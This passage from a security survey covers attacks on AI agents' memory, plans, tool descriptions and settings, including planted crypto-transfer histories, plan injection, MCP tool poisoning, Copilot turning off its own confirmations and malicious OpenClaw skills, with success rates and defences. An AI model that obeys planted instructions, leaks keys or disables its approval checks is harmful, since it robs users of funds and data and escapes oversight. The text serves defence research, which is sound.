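The researchers also wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent for Cosmos, another blockchain network. A test transfer then went to the researchers' address instead of the one the user had given. This version of the attack requires write access to the database, which is harder to get than a Discord account.

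### Planted history compared with prompt injection

To measure the difference, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attacks on them. They put the same hostile text either in a tool's output, as in ordinary prompt injection, or in a summary of the agent's past actions. The tool-output version had an advantage because it came in a persuasive message that named the user and the model.

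The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most resistant of the four models tested. "Voting and NFTs" covers voting in online organisations and creating unique digital tokens.

| Agent's instructions | Type of task | Attack success, tool output | Attack success, planted history | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Basic transfers and staking | 0% | 80.0% | 21 of 25 |
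| Standard | Trading | 0.8% | 73.9% | 74 of 78 |
| Standard | Voting and NFTs | 5.7% | 78.2% | 31 of 32 |
| Security warnings | Basic transfers and staking | 0% | 48.0% | 22 of 25 |
| Security warnings | Trading | 0.3% | 56.9% | 73 of 78 |
| Security warnings | Voting and NFTs | 4.8% | 31.5% | 31 of 32 |
| Ask before any transaction | Basic transfers and staking | 0% | 18.0% | 12 of 25 |
| Ask before any transaction | Trading | 0.2% | 35.9% | 61 of 78 |
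| Ask before any transaction | Voting and NFTs | 4.0% | 59.7% | 28 of 32 |

Telling the agent to ask the user first helped least with votes and NFTs. One planted record in that group described a vote as approved in advance, with no confirmation needed. The model decides whether to ask, so text that misleads it about the task can also lead it to skip the question. The instruction also reduced the number of trading tasks GPT-4o completed, from 68 of 78 under standard instructions to 11, probably because the benchmark had no user to answer.

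These rates cover only the last stage of an attack. The benchmark put the hostile history straight into the model's input, so the attacker did not have to get it saved or retrieved. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

Further training worked much better than instructions. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary ones. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more harmless tasks than before. However, this test used only single-step tasks, where a false history is harder to disguise.

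### Plan injection in web agents

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, extended the work to agents that browse the web. They describe the model's input as c = (p, d, k, h, P), where p is the user's request, d is outside data such as web pages, k is fixed knowledge including the system prompt, h is the session's history and P is the plan. Plan injection changes only the plan:

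c* = (p, d, k, h, P ⊕ δ)

Here δ is the attacker's text and ⊕ means inserting it.

The researchers tested this on Agent-E, in which a planner lists the steps and a second component carries them out in the browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the plan and adjusts the plan if necessary. Agent-E starts each session afresh, so an attacker can't use history from earlier sessions, but the plan lasts until the task is finished.

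The planner usually rejected steps that had nothing to do with the request, and an unrelated instruction to send out private data never succeeded. Matching the step to the subject of the task raised the success rate to 35.6%, and adding linking steps raised it to 53.3%. For a user looking for a recipe, the linking steps were to find restaurants serving the dish and to look up the user's address to see which was nearest, so that sending the address to the attacker's site seemed like a logical next step.

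The attacker's goal mattered as much as the wording. Steps that matched the subject of the task changed the agent's stated opinion in 94.7% of runs and inserted an advertisement in 78.7%, but made it give a wrong fact in only 18.7%. The agent can check facts against the pages it reads, but not opinions such as which gadget was the most influential.

To compare plan injection with prompt injection, the researchers used each to try to obtain the user's name, address and date of birth in 45 browsing tasks. Without defences, both succeeded more than 80% of the time. After the researchers added safety guidelines and put tags around web content, prompt injection mostly failed, but plan injection still succeeded in 46% of attempts on Agent-E. Overall, they report that plan injection succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt injections.

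The tags protected only web content, so the plan reached the model without protection. The comparison is good evidence that defences built for web pages don't cover the plan. It is weaker evidence that models trust plans more than web pages, since both attacks did well when neither the plan nor the web content was protected.

A second agent, Browser-use, did worse under the same defences, at 63%. Patlan and colleagues describe it as choosing one step at a time without a separate plan, so the attack targeted its history. They attribute the difference to Agent-E's planner. But the ElizaOS paper, which shares several authors, describes Browser-use as also having a high-level planner, so the explanation is uncertain.

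### Who can write to a plan

Each of these plan-injection rates assumes that the attacker has already changed the plan. Patlan and colleagues call their attacker weak because it can't alter the request, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. In practice, though, write access to someone's stored plan is harder to get than a web page of one's own. It is realistic in three situations:

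- **The agent keeps its state in the browser or elsewhere on the user's device.** If the files have no encryption or access controls, a malicious browser extension may be able to change them.
- **A third party stores the state.** An intruder at the storage company, or a dishonest employee, could edit it without the user knowing. Researchers found a DeepSeek database open to the internet in January 2025, with chat contexts and access keys in it. That case involved exposed data, and the paper doesn't mention anyone altering it.
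- **Several people or agents share a memory.** The Discord attack on ElizaOS needed no access to the database at all.

Outsiders have much less chance of editing a conversation that a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps on its own servers. A plan like Agent-E's is also hard to attack because it exists only during one task, so the attacker would need access at the right moment. Malware with full control of a computer can often steal passwords without altering the plan. Altering the agent's state is more useful when the attacker can't get the valuable thing directly. For example, an intruder who could edit ElizaOS's history but not read the wallet's key could still get the agent to send the money.

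An attacker may also influence the plan while the agent is writing it. In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) disguised hostile text as tool results or documents that a planner reads before it starts, which requires no access to stored state. Wang reports the highest success rate, 68%, for GPT-5 and concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the study counts an attack as successful only if a reviewer, running on the same model as the planner, reports that the plan has gone wrong. An attack that the reviewer misses counts as a failure. With GPT-4o, the plans changed considerably, yet the reviewer approved them. The study supports the claim that planted text can change a plan, but its ranking of models is unreliable.

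### Newer models and ignored warnings

Plan injection also works on more recent models. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, inserted a hostile step into the plans of agents running on five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most versions of the step succeeded in 38% to 72% of runs, but one that replaced the plan's stated goal succeeded in only 4%. Hostile instructions in a tool's output succeeded in about 2%. The plan attacker had a large advantage because the test reinserted the step whenever the agent revised its plan.

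The agents in this study reviewed their own plans and often flagged the hostile step. The software recorded the warning but continued the run, because developers had designed these reviews to improve the agent's work, not to stop attacks. When Wang made any warning end the run, attack success fell to 2% or less on all five models, and the change mistakenly stopped at most 2% of harmless tasks. In a larger set of tasks, Grok-4.3 still failed in almost a third of cases because the software couldn't interpret its warnings.

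### Signed records and a log of real actions

Software can detect edits to a stored plan by signing each record with a code computed from its contents and a secret key, then discarding any record whose code doesn't match. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes such a check outside the model, so that an unsigned record never reaches the model's input. This would catch the extra pack of pens if the attacker can't get the key. *MemLineage* (2026), a scheme that signs entries separately for each writer, also depends on who holds the keys. A browser extension that could read the key could sign its own version of the plan, so the key is safer on a server than beside the plan.

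Signing records does not help when hostile text arrives through an approved route, because a signature shows who wrote a record but not whether it is true. ElizaOS itself saved the Discord message, so it would have signed the message. Rahman and Kim tested a related case, in which an attacker had taken over a plugin with permission to write to memory. Despite the signatures, forged records succeeded in 99–100% of attempts on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

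Rahman and Kim's attack used records like the false confirmation in the shopping example. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) introduced this method, in which the attacker forges the agent's past reasoning so that the agent skips a safety step. It also proposed a filter for suspicious wording, which stopped the original forgeries. After Rahman and Kim had a language model reword the forgeries, the filter gave no protection.

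Their own defence ignores the wording and instead checks a separate log of the safety steps the agent has actually carried out. Trusted code keeps this log, and neither the model nor the attacker can write to it. If the agent tries to skip a step because its memory lists the step as done, the software looks for a log entry matching that step and that particular item. If there is none, the agent has to perform the step. In tests on three models, which included a purchase that needed the user's confirmation, the attack success rate fell to 0% and the defence blocked no legitimate skips. With 1,000 entries in the log, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds.

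The log protects only the decisions developers connect to it. It would expose the false confirmation but not stop the agent from adding the pens. Entries also stay valid indefinitely unless someone sets an expiry date, so a source the agent checked last year would still count as checked. A signed plan and a log therefore address different attacks, and an agent that spends money needs both.

### Checking each step against the request

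Plan injection leaves the user's original request unchanged, so the request is a natural standard for judging a plan. Agent-E's planner already compares the two, but it also sees the altered plan, and a well-chosen chain of steps can mislead it. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) uses a second planner that sees only the user's request. This planner lists the actions the request could justify, and the software checks each proposed action against the list. On a standard set of prompt injections, attack success fell from 72.8% to 0%, with false alarms in 1.49% of cases.

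They did not test the method on altered plans, but it should work there, since a planner given only "order printer paper" would be unlikely to list pens. It works less well for open-ended requests. If a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, the second planner can't list the right actions in advance.

Wang compared the current plan with a clean one and stopped the agent if the Jaccard distance between them was above 0.6. This distance is 1 minus the fraction of all items in the two plans that appear in both. If the items are whole steps, adding one step to a five-step plan gives a distance of 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, so the comparison alone would miss it. Combined with the agent's own review, the comparison let through 1.1% of attacks, the lowest rate of four defences. However, an attacker who could try eight versions of the added step got past the combined defence in more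 than half of the runs.

Some defences assume that the plan is sound. For agents that make a plan and then execute it, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines an attack as successful if the agent makes a call outside the plan or uses a corrupted value. Under this definition, an agent that follows an altered plan exactly has behaved correctly. Such a defence therefore needs a separate guarantee that nobody has changed the plan.

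### Approval for costly actions

For payments, the software can require approval that the model cannot skip. In the ElizaOS study, Patlan and colleagues suggest confirmation by email or phone notification, or a fixed list of addresses the agent may pay. Either could have stopped the redirected transfer. The researchers regard manual confirmation as a last resort because people use these agents to avoid such work. A fixed list is inconvenient for anyone who often pays new addresses. But blockchain payments are irreversible, so a short delay seems reasonable for large sums or unfamiliar recipients.

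The approval screen has to take the amount and address from the payment itself, because a false history could also affect a summary written by the model. *PerMIT* (2026) labels stored text by its source and mathematically proves what its protections guarantee. Its guarantee for actions holds only if the display is accurate and the user intends the exact action shown, so it does not cover a user who taps "approve" without reading the address.

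## Altering tool settings and instruction files in coding agents

An approval step protects the user only while the agent's settings require it. Coding agents such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code keep many of these settings in ordinary files, often in the project folder where the agent works. The agents read code, web pages and bug reports written by strangers, and can also edit files and run commands. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways to change which tools such an agent had, what the tools did and when the agent had to ask for approval.

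### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common way to connect agents to outside tools. A company that wants agents to use its calendar, for instance, provides a program called an MCP server. The agent's software connects to the server, receives a list of tools, and adds the list to the model's input. Each tool is listed with a name, a description and the values it accepts.

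A tool's description is part of the model's input, so whoever writes it can include instructions that the model may obey. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this attack, called tool-description poisoning, on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The example tool added two numbers, but its description included instructions to first read the user's MCP settings and private SSH key and pass them to the tool in an extra field. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation window didn't show the key.

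A hostile tool can cause harm even if the agent never uses it. In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and to a hostile server with the adding tool. The adding tool's description included a claim that all email had to go to a particular address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every message to that address through the trusted email tool, even when the user had named someone else. Simon Willison, a software developer, warns against giving one agent private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, a combination that MCP makes easy to create.

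Some agents ask the user to approve a server's tools when installing it, but the server can later send a different tool description. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to malicious updates on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages.

Invariant Labs demonstrated these attacks on one product in April 2025 and gave no success rates. Newer models may refuse such crude instructions more often, but better models would not fix the confirmation window, because users can't object to something it doesn't show them.

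### Cursor's approval of a name

In *CVE-2025-54136*, published in August 2025, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu of the security firm Check Point described a similar flaw in Cursor's own approvals. An attacker could exploit it without misleading the model. Cursor looked for MCP settings in the project folder whenever the user opened a project. Each entry in the settings had a name and a command that Cursor would run on the user's computer. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but linked the approval only to the entry's name.

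An attacker with access to a shared project could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project and approves the entry.
3. The attacker replaces the command but keeps the name.
4. When the colleague next updates the project or reopens Cursor, the new command runs without a prompt.

The command ran again each time the colleague opened the project, so the attacker could keep getting back in. Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), adds that someone could also edit the file directly on the victim's machine.

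According to the official description on Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, an attacker using a shared project needs permission to write to it, and the victim must already have approved an entry there. The attacker could be a dishonest contributor or someone who has stolen a contributor's account, but not a random website. The Hacker News gives the flaw a severity of 7.2 out of 10, while Intruder lists 8.8. Tenable reports that nobody had exploited it before the disclosure.

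Cursor released a fix on 29 July 2025, 13 days after Check Point reported the flaw. The release notes didn't mention it, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version themselves. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval request, so approval now covers the entry's content as well as its name.

### Copilot's permission to edit its own settings

GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asked the user for confirmation before running a command but not before editing a file in the project. One of those files held the editor's settings, including an experimental option that switched off all of Copilot's confirmations. Copilot could therefore edit that file to turn the option on, then run commands without asking the user.

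Johann Rehberger, who had earlier planted false memories in ChatGPT and Gemini, demonstrated this in the Embrace The Red post *GitHub Copilot*. He put instructions in a source code file, although a web page, bug report or tool output could also have carried them. When the developer asked Copilot about the file, the model turned on the option and then ran a command Rehberger had chosen. In one demonstration it opened the calculator, and in another it downloaded malware that gave him remote control of the machine.

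VS Code treated the settings file as the developer's own choices, although Copilot could also write to it. Copilot could edit files without asking because developers don't want constant prompts, and project settings were stored beside the code because that makes them easier to share. Together, these two design decisions let an attacker use planted text to make Copilot turn off the approval prompts that would have stopped the attack.

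Rehberger reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it that August. Two other researchers had also found it, which suggests that an attacker could have too. According to Wiz, the fix requires users to approve configuration changes that affect security.

This repair works only if Microsoft has identified every such change. Rehberger had already found other files that Copilot could use to run code, such as those listing automated tasks and MCP servers. He also noted that developers often use several agents in one project, so one agent could rewrite another's permissions. In November 2025, a researcher wrote on X that he had bypassed the repair and that Microsoft had released another, tracked as CVE-2025-64660. The post, which Intruder reproduces, does not explain the bypass.

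### MemoryTrap and the installation script

Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code described earlier, in April 2026 and traced it to npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. npm lets a package run a script during installation. The hostile script ran with the developer's permissions, so it could alter Claude Code's files without manipulating the model.

The script changed three parts of the set-up:

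- It overwrote the memory files of every project. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of such files into the system prompt.
- It added a hook that ran before each of the user's requests and put its output into the model's input.
- It changed the start-up file of the command line, so that Claude Code turned its automatic memory back on at every launch, even if the developer had disabled it.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key. The agent recommended a source file that the developer would share with colleagues and advised against the usual safer places. Cisco gives no success rates, but the attack could harm people who never installed the package, because the insecure code would reach them through the shared project.

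Anthropic's fix removed user memories from the system prompt, which gave the memory files less authority over the model but didn't stop scripts from writing to them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account and deliberately lets scripts running under that account change settings and memories. It also said that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

Anthropic has a point, because a hostile script with the user's rights could steal passwords directly, whatever agent the user runs. But in this case the agent suggested installing the package, and a project may depend on hundreds of packages that no developer has time to read. A changed memory can also keep causing harm after the developer removes the package. Idan Habler, a Cisco researcher, told Help Net Security that companies should govern an agent's memory as strictly as its passwords, with a record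 of where each entry came from, an expiry date and explicit authorisation.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

Users of the personal agent OpenClaw often install malicious skills themselves. Skills contain instructions and sometimes scripts, and most users get them from a public registry called ClawHub (VirusTotal, 2026). In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported (The Hacker News, 2026).

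Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, the best-known of several figures that security firms published that month. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

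The other firms counted different things. Bitdefender reported malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed. Snyk (2026) audited skills for several agents and reported a 13% chance that a skill had a critical security flaw, but such a flaw may be an honest mistake. *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that the automatic code analysis in another large study could confuse malicious skills with careless ones and with legitimate security tools. Koi's figure is a better guide to deliberate attacks because a Koi researcher checked every finding in the main campaign.

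Most of the ClawHavoc skills tricked the user rather than attacking the model. Their professional-looking instructions told the user to install another program first, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners couldn't open. A few skills outside the campaign hid the attack in their code. Two of them searched a prediction market as advertised, but each search also gave the attacker control of the machine.

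OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, check every skill. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the exposed control panels, co-wrote the announcement. TechInformed reports that the system computes a hash of each skill (a short code that changes if the contents change) and looks for it among known files. VirusTotal also analyses what the skill does. According to ITDigest, ClawHub automatically approves harmless skills, puts warnings on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. The system rescans every active skill daily.

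OpenClaw had warned that this was "not a silver bullet". Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. In one, the attacker had added 22 MB of padding to a file because many scanners skip very large files. Another firm had exposed this skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

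Another of the five skills offered financial advice. Each time the user asked a question, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the advice at any time without changing the skill, so rescanning it would find nothing new. OpenClaw removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

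### Skills, identity files and knowledge compared

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm an attacker could do by altering different parts of an OpenClaw agent. They connected the agent to a Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and files on a Mac mini. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as refunding customers or emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger.

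For each outcome, they altered one part of the state at a time. "Knowledge" covers the agent's memory file and, in half the cases, earlier messages in the same conversation. "Identity files" set the agent's character and rules and describe its owner. An attack succeeded only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table gives the success rates. Its last two columns separate skills containing hostile text from skills containing hostile scripts.

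| Model | Nothing altered | Knowledge | Identity files | Skills, overall | Skills: text | Skills: scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% | 3.3% | 100% |

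The overall rate for skills combines very different results for text and scripts, because being more careful helps a model only with material it reads. Opus almost never obeyed hostile text in a skill, and its rate was below the 10% measured with nothing altered. But it ran every hostile script, because it didn't read the scripts first. GPT-5.4 did better with scripts because it sometimes read them and refused.

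Altering the identity files worked by changing whom the agent trusted. In one case, the researchers added their own web address to the owner's profile as a backup location. When asked to back up its settings, the agent uploaded the owner's credentials to that address. It had refused the same task before the change.

The rates for knowledge and identity files probably overstate what an outsider could achieve. The researchers made these changes by sending prompts over Telegram, the kind of channel an owner uses, and an agent may trust such messages more than a web page. The rates for skills apply only if the owner has already installed the hostile skill. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens after an attacker gets in than of how easy it is to get in.

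The best defence Wang and colleagues tested was a checklist for the agent to go through before any action with serious consequences. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reduced the attack success rate from 89.2% to 17.5% for altered knowledge and from 85.4% to 9.2% for altered identity files. For skills, the rate was still 63.8%, because a script can do damage without the model considering the action. The checklist also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't use it, and attack success rates stayed above 70%.

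### Why the software trusted the changes

Copilot's flaw is the clearest example of a recurring fault in these cases. The model that read a stranger's text could also change the rules meant to limit what that text could make it do. An injection that would normally have triggered a confirmation prompt could turn the prompt off first. Once the option was on, VS Code treated it as the developer's own choice.

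Claude Code had a similar problem, but a script made the changes. The agent ran the script as part of its work, and the script had the same access to the agent's instructions as the developer did. In the MCP demonstrations, the hostile server couldn't edit any settings, but its description still changed how the agent used another company's tool.

Cursor's flaw fits less well, because a person with access to the project made the change and the model played no part. But as in the other cases, the software didn't detect the change or check who had made it, so an approval or a setting remained valid after someone other than the user had changed what it meant.

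### Pinned versions

Invariant Labs recommends that agents pin their tools. The agent's software stores a hash of each tool and its description when the user approves the tool, and refuses to use it if the hash later changes. This would stop a rug pull that alters the description. Cursor could also have used a hash to detect the replaced command.

Pinning preserves whatever the user approved, including a tool that was malicious from the start. It also detects changes only in what the software hashes. If an MCP server runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change what a tool does without changing its description. The financial-advice skill had a similar gap, because its recommendations came from a website. An approved MCP entry may also run a script stored elsewhere in the project, so a hash of the entry alone would not detect a change to the script.

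Pinned tools also miss security fixes until someone approves the new version, so pinning is safest where someone reviews updates promptly. For a small team with a few important tools, pinning seems worth the effort.

### Renewed approval

Cursor now asks the user for approval again whenever an entry changes, so useful updates can go through without every update being trusted. The user still has to understand the change, which would be easier if the prompt showed the old and new commands side by side. A prompt that showed only the tool's name would repeat the original mistake.

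Frequent approval prompts can make people careless. Cursor asks for approval again even when the only change is an added space, which is safe but may teach users to click "approve" without reading. MemoryTrap also began when a user approved installing missing packages, because the request looked routine. Prompts are more useful when they are rare and describe a consequence the user can judge, such as a tool gaining access to a password file.

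Removing the confirmation prompts altogether would be premature. GitHub's Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot and could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, the model he found most resistant, according to The Stack. He expects better models to need fewer confirmations eventually. His tests date from 2025, but the script results for Opus 4.6 show that a newer model can still run hostile code it hasn't examined.

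### Settings the agent cannot write

The most direct remedy for Copilot's flaw is to keep approval settings where the agent can't change them. The software would then reject the edit even if the model failed to recognise an attack. The agent could no longer set up its own tools or adjust its permissions on request, but the inconvenience seems small because people change these settings much less often than they edit code.

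A written rule telling the agent not to change the files is a poor safeguard. Wang and colleagues tested an instruction to seek approval before making changes, and it blocked nearly as many legitimate updates as hostile ones.

The restriction also has to cover every program the agent starts. Even if Claude Code's editing tool blocked changes to the hooks file, an installation script started by the agent could still modify the file directly, because it runs under the developer's account. The operating system normally treats that script like any other program the developer runs.

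## Can the operating system protect an agent's own files?

Every program that changes a file has to go through the operating system, whether it is an agent's editing tool or an installation script like the one in MemoryTrap. The operating system applies fixed rules and never interprets hostile text, so it can refuse a change even when an attacker has completely misled the model. Chen and colleagues tested how far Linux can protect an agent's memory, instructions and settings. They found that it could block, record and undo hostile changes, but that it was hard to distinguish these from the changes an agent needs to make.

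### Changes the agent has permission to make

In a self-state attack, a misled agent uses its legitimate permissions to make a hostile change to its own files. An administrator can block a forbidden server because the agent has no good reason to contact it, but can't block all writes to the memory file, because an agent with a memory has to update it.

The agent that pays a small firm's invoices might add a line to its memory file on Monday, noting that a supplier now bills in two parts. On Tuesday, after reading a hostile email, it might add a line with a false bank account for another supplier. Both times, the agent's user account adds about 60 bytes to the same file. A rule based only on the user account, file, operation and size must allow both lines or block both.

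Chen and colleagues put this formally. Let π(x) be the information a rule receives about an operation x. Suppose there is an attack a and a legitimate update ℓ for which

π(a) = π(ℓ)

The rule then has to give the same answer for both, however well someone has designed it.

This follows logically, but only for attacks that match a legitimate update. If an agent never needs to edit its own approval settings, a rule can block all such edits without blocking legitimate work. A rule that receives more information, such as the text or its source, might also distinguish Monday's line from Tuesday's. In practice, the usefulness of these rules depends on how often an agent's normal work looks like an attack.

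### How the researchers tested it

Chen and colleagues built a small agent that works like OpenClaw and stores its state in similar files. They collected 55 attack runs. In 35, hostile text in a user's message, a file or a tool's output led the model to change the agent's files. In the other 20, the researchers made the change directly from the agent's account, for example by deleting a file.

The attacks ranged from replacing a whole file to changing four bytes or fewer, which is enough to alter a digit. Some only made a file unreadable, which can be as harmful as editing it because an agent that can't read its rules may act as if it had none.

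The comparison set had 60 normal runs, with each of 20 tasks repeated three times. The tasks covered coding, knowledge work, computer operations and general assistance. The agent changed its own files in 32 of the 60 runs. Another 176 normal runs served as training data for the detectors that needed it.

The study assumes the attacker has already misled the agent, so it doesn't show how often attackers succeed in doing so. It tests only one test agent, on Linux. Chen and colleagues expect the same basic problem on Windows and macOS, but not the same percentages.

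### Locking the files

The researchers tried five ways of locking MEMORY.md, the agent's main memory file, and tested six operations against each.

| Lock | Blocked | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file that the agent owns | Overwriting, adding text, emptying | Replacing, deleting, restoring write permission and then overwriting |
| Read-only file that the administrator owns | Overwriting, adding text, emptying, restoring write permission | Replacing, deleting |
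| Immutable file | All six | None |
| AppArmor | All six | None |
| Landlock | All six | None |

Read-only files gave weak protection because permission to delete or replace a file comes from the folder it is in. An agent that could write to the folder could replace a read-only memory file without editing it.

The other three locks don't have this gap. Nobody can change an immutable file until an administrator removes its protection. AppArmor and Landlock are Linux features that limit which files a program can change, even when the files' ordinary permissions would allow the change. But all three also blocked an update the operator had approved, because the update came from the same account as the attack.

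Programs can also change a file in ways other than those six operations. For example, a program that opened a file before someone locked it may still be able to write to it afterwards. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents such as OpenClaw in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what they can reach), therefore replaces each protected file with a fresh copy when locking it, so that the program's earlier access no longer works. *Understand Filesystem Controls*, part of NemoClaw's documentation, describes this step. It also warns that NemoClaw silently skips its Landlock rules on versions of Linux too old to support them, so an owner could wrongly believe the rules were active.

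Asking the model to guard the files has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues tested a written rule on OpenClaw that told the model to seek approval. The rule cut the share of hostile changes that reached the files from 87% to 5%, averaged over four models. But it also cut the share of legitimate updates that got through from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Some of the blocked updates might have gone through later with the owner's approval, but the agent could no longer learn by itself.

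### Detectors and false alarms

An owner could also let changes through and watch for suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues tested several detectors, including three established security tools and CART, a simple classifier that learns from examples. In the table, a system call is a program's request to the operating system.

| Detector | What raises an alarm | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged |
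|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any difference in the agent's files after a run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | The agent, or a program it started, changing one of these files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | A sequence of system calls absent from the training runs | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| CART | A write whose size or timing resembles an attack | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 normal runs in which the agent changed its own files and none of the other 28. It detected changes rather than attacks, which is of little use for files that are meant to change. STIDE was worse because it also flagged 26 of the 28 runs in which the agent's files stayed the same.

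CART raised far fewer false alarms, but it works only on writes whose size the system has recorded. It could not assess 32 of the attacks, and it caught 15 of all 55, or 27%. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0% to 13.3% for the false alarm rate and from about 42% to 90% for the detection rate on attacks it could assess.

Learning what is normal for each kind of work helped only a little. With it, a simpler detector that also used size and timing flagged 7 of 60 normal runs instead of 10, and caught 20 of 23 attacks instead of 19.

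Even CART's false alarm rate of 5% is high if attacks are rare. Assume that 1 run in 100 contains an attack and that the attacks are of the same kinds as in the study. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 would contain an attack and 9,900 would be normal. CART would catch about 27 of the attacks and flag 5% of the normal runs, or 495. The share of its alarms that were real would be

27 / (27 + 495) ≈ 5%

CART would raise about 18 false alarms for every real one and still miss 73 attacks. AIDE would catch about 95 attacks but raise 5,280 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. If only 1 run in 1,000 contained an attack, about 0.5% of CART's alarms would be real.

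Given these numbers, software shouldn't automatically undo every change that raises an alarm. An alarm from CART could still be useful if it triggered a simple step, such as showing the owner the new line in the memory file.

The system's records are more useful once someone suspects an attack. Chen and colleagues compared 21 successful attacks with 21 normal runs of the same tasks. In every run, the records showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it. They also linked the change to a file the agent had read earlier in 12 of the 13 attacks where the researchers could check for such a link, and in all 13 of the matching normal runs, so the link was no sign of an attack. In the other eight attacks, the hostile text had arrived in a user's message or over the network, so there was no file to trace.

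### Backups out of the agent's reach

Backups make it possible to restore an agent's files even if the attack wasn't recognised as it happened. The researchers damaged the agent's files and then restored them from two kinds of backup, one under the agent's own account and one under a protected account. Both backups restored the files after ordinary damage. When the attack also deleted every backup it could reach, only the protected one survived. In further tests with eight attacks, the protected backup restored the files exactly each time.

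NemoClaw's check on its settings file has the same weakness as a backup the agent can reach. NemoClaw stores a hash of the file to detect changes, but according to NVIDIA, the agent's account owns this hash by default. An attacker who changed the settings could change the hash too, so NemoClaw doesn't rely on it at start-up. If the administrator owns the hash, NemoClaw starts only if the settings match it.

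Even with a protected backup, the owner must decide which copy to restore. The latest copy may already contain the false bank account, while an older one may lack weeks of useful notes. The researchers always knew which copy was clean, but a victim may not discover a false memory until much later, when the agent acts on it.

How much is lost by restoring an old copy of the agent's state also depends on the agent's work. Across 236 normal runs, the agent changed an average of 0.15 parts of its state per run when coding and 2.09 when doing computer operations. The owner of an operations agent would therefore usually lose more changes by restoring an old copy.

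### A separate route for updates

Chen and colleagues conclude that updating an agent's state should be a security decision of its own, separate from ordinary permission to write files. They suggest three ways to do this:

- A trusted program, called an update broker, makes the changes on the agent's behalf.
- The agent can change its state only during a set update phase.
- Different kinds of state have different permissions.

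With a broker, Linux would stop the agent from writing to the files, and the agent would send each proposed change to the broker instead. The broker could use information that a file rule doesn't, such as the agent's current task and the source of the new text. The formal argument would no longer apply, because Monday's line and Tuesday's would no longer look the same. But the broker would still need a good way to decide which changes to allow, and Chen and colleagues did not build or test one.

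NemoClaw already allows a manual version of the update phase. By default, the agent can write to its own settings folder to install skills and manage its configuration. NVIDIA warns that a misled agent could use this access to send its model requests to an attacker's server. It recommends locking the folder after set-up for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, and leaving it writable for software development.

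The operator can change the lock from outside the sandbox while the agent is running, according to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*. But NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* says the operator must recreate the sandbox to change the Landlock rules.

The lock covers the agent's memory and skills as well as its settings, so a locked agent can't update them with what it learns. Unlocking them opens the agent to attack again, so the operator would need to keep it away from emails and web pages until the update was finished. This seems manageable for settings that change once a month, but not for a memory that changes every day.

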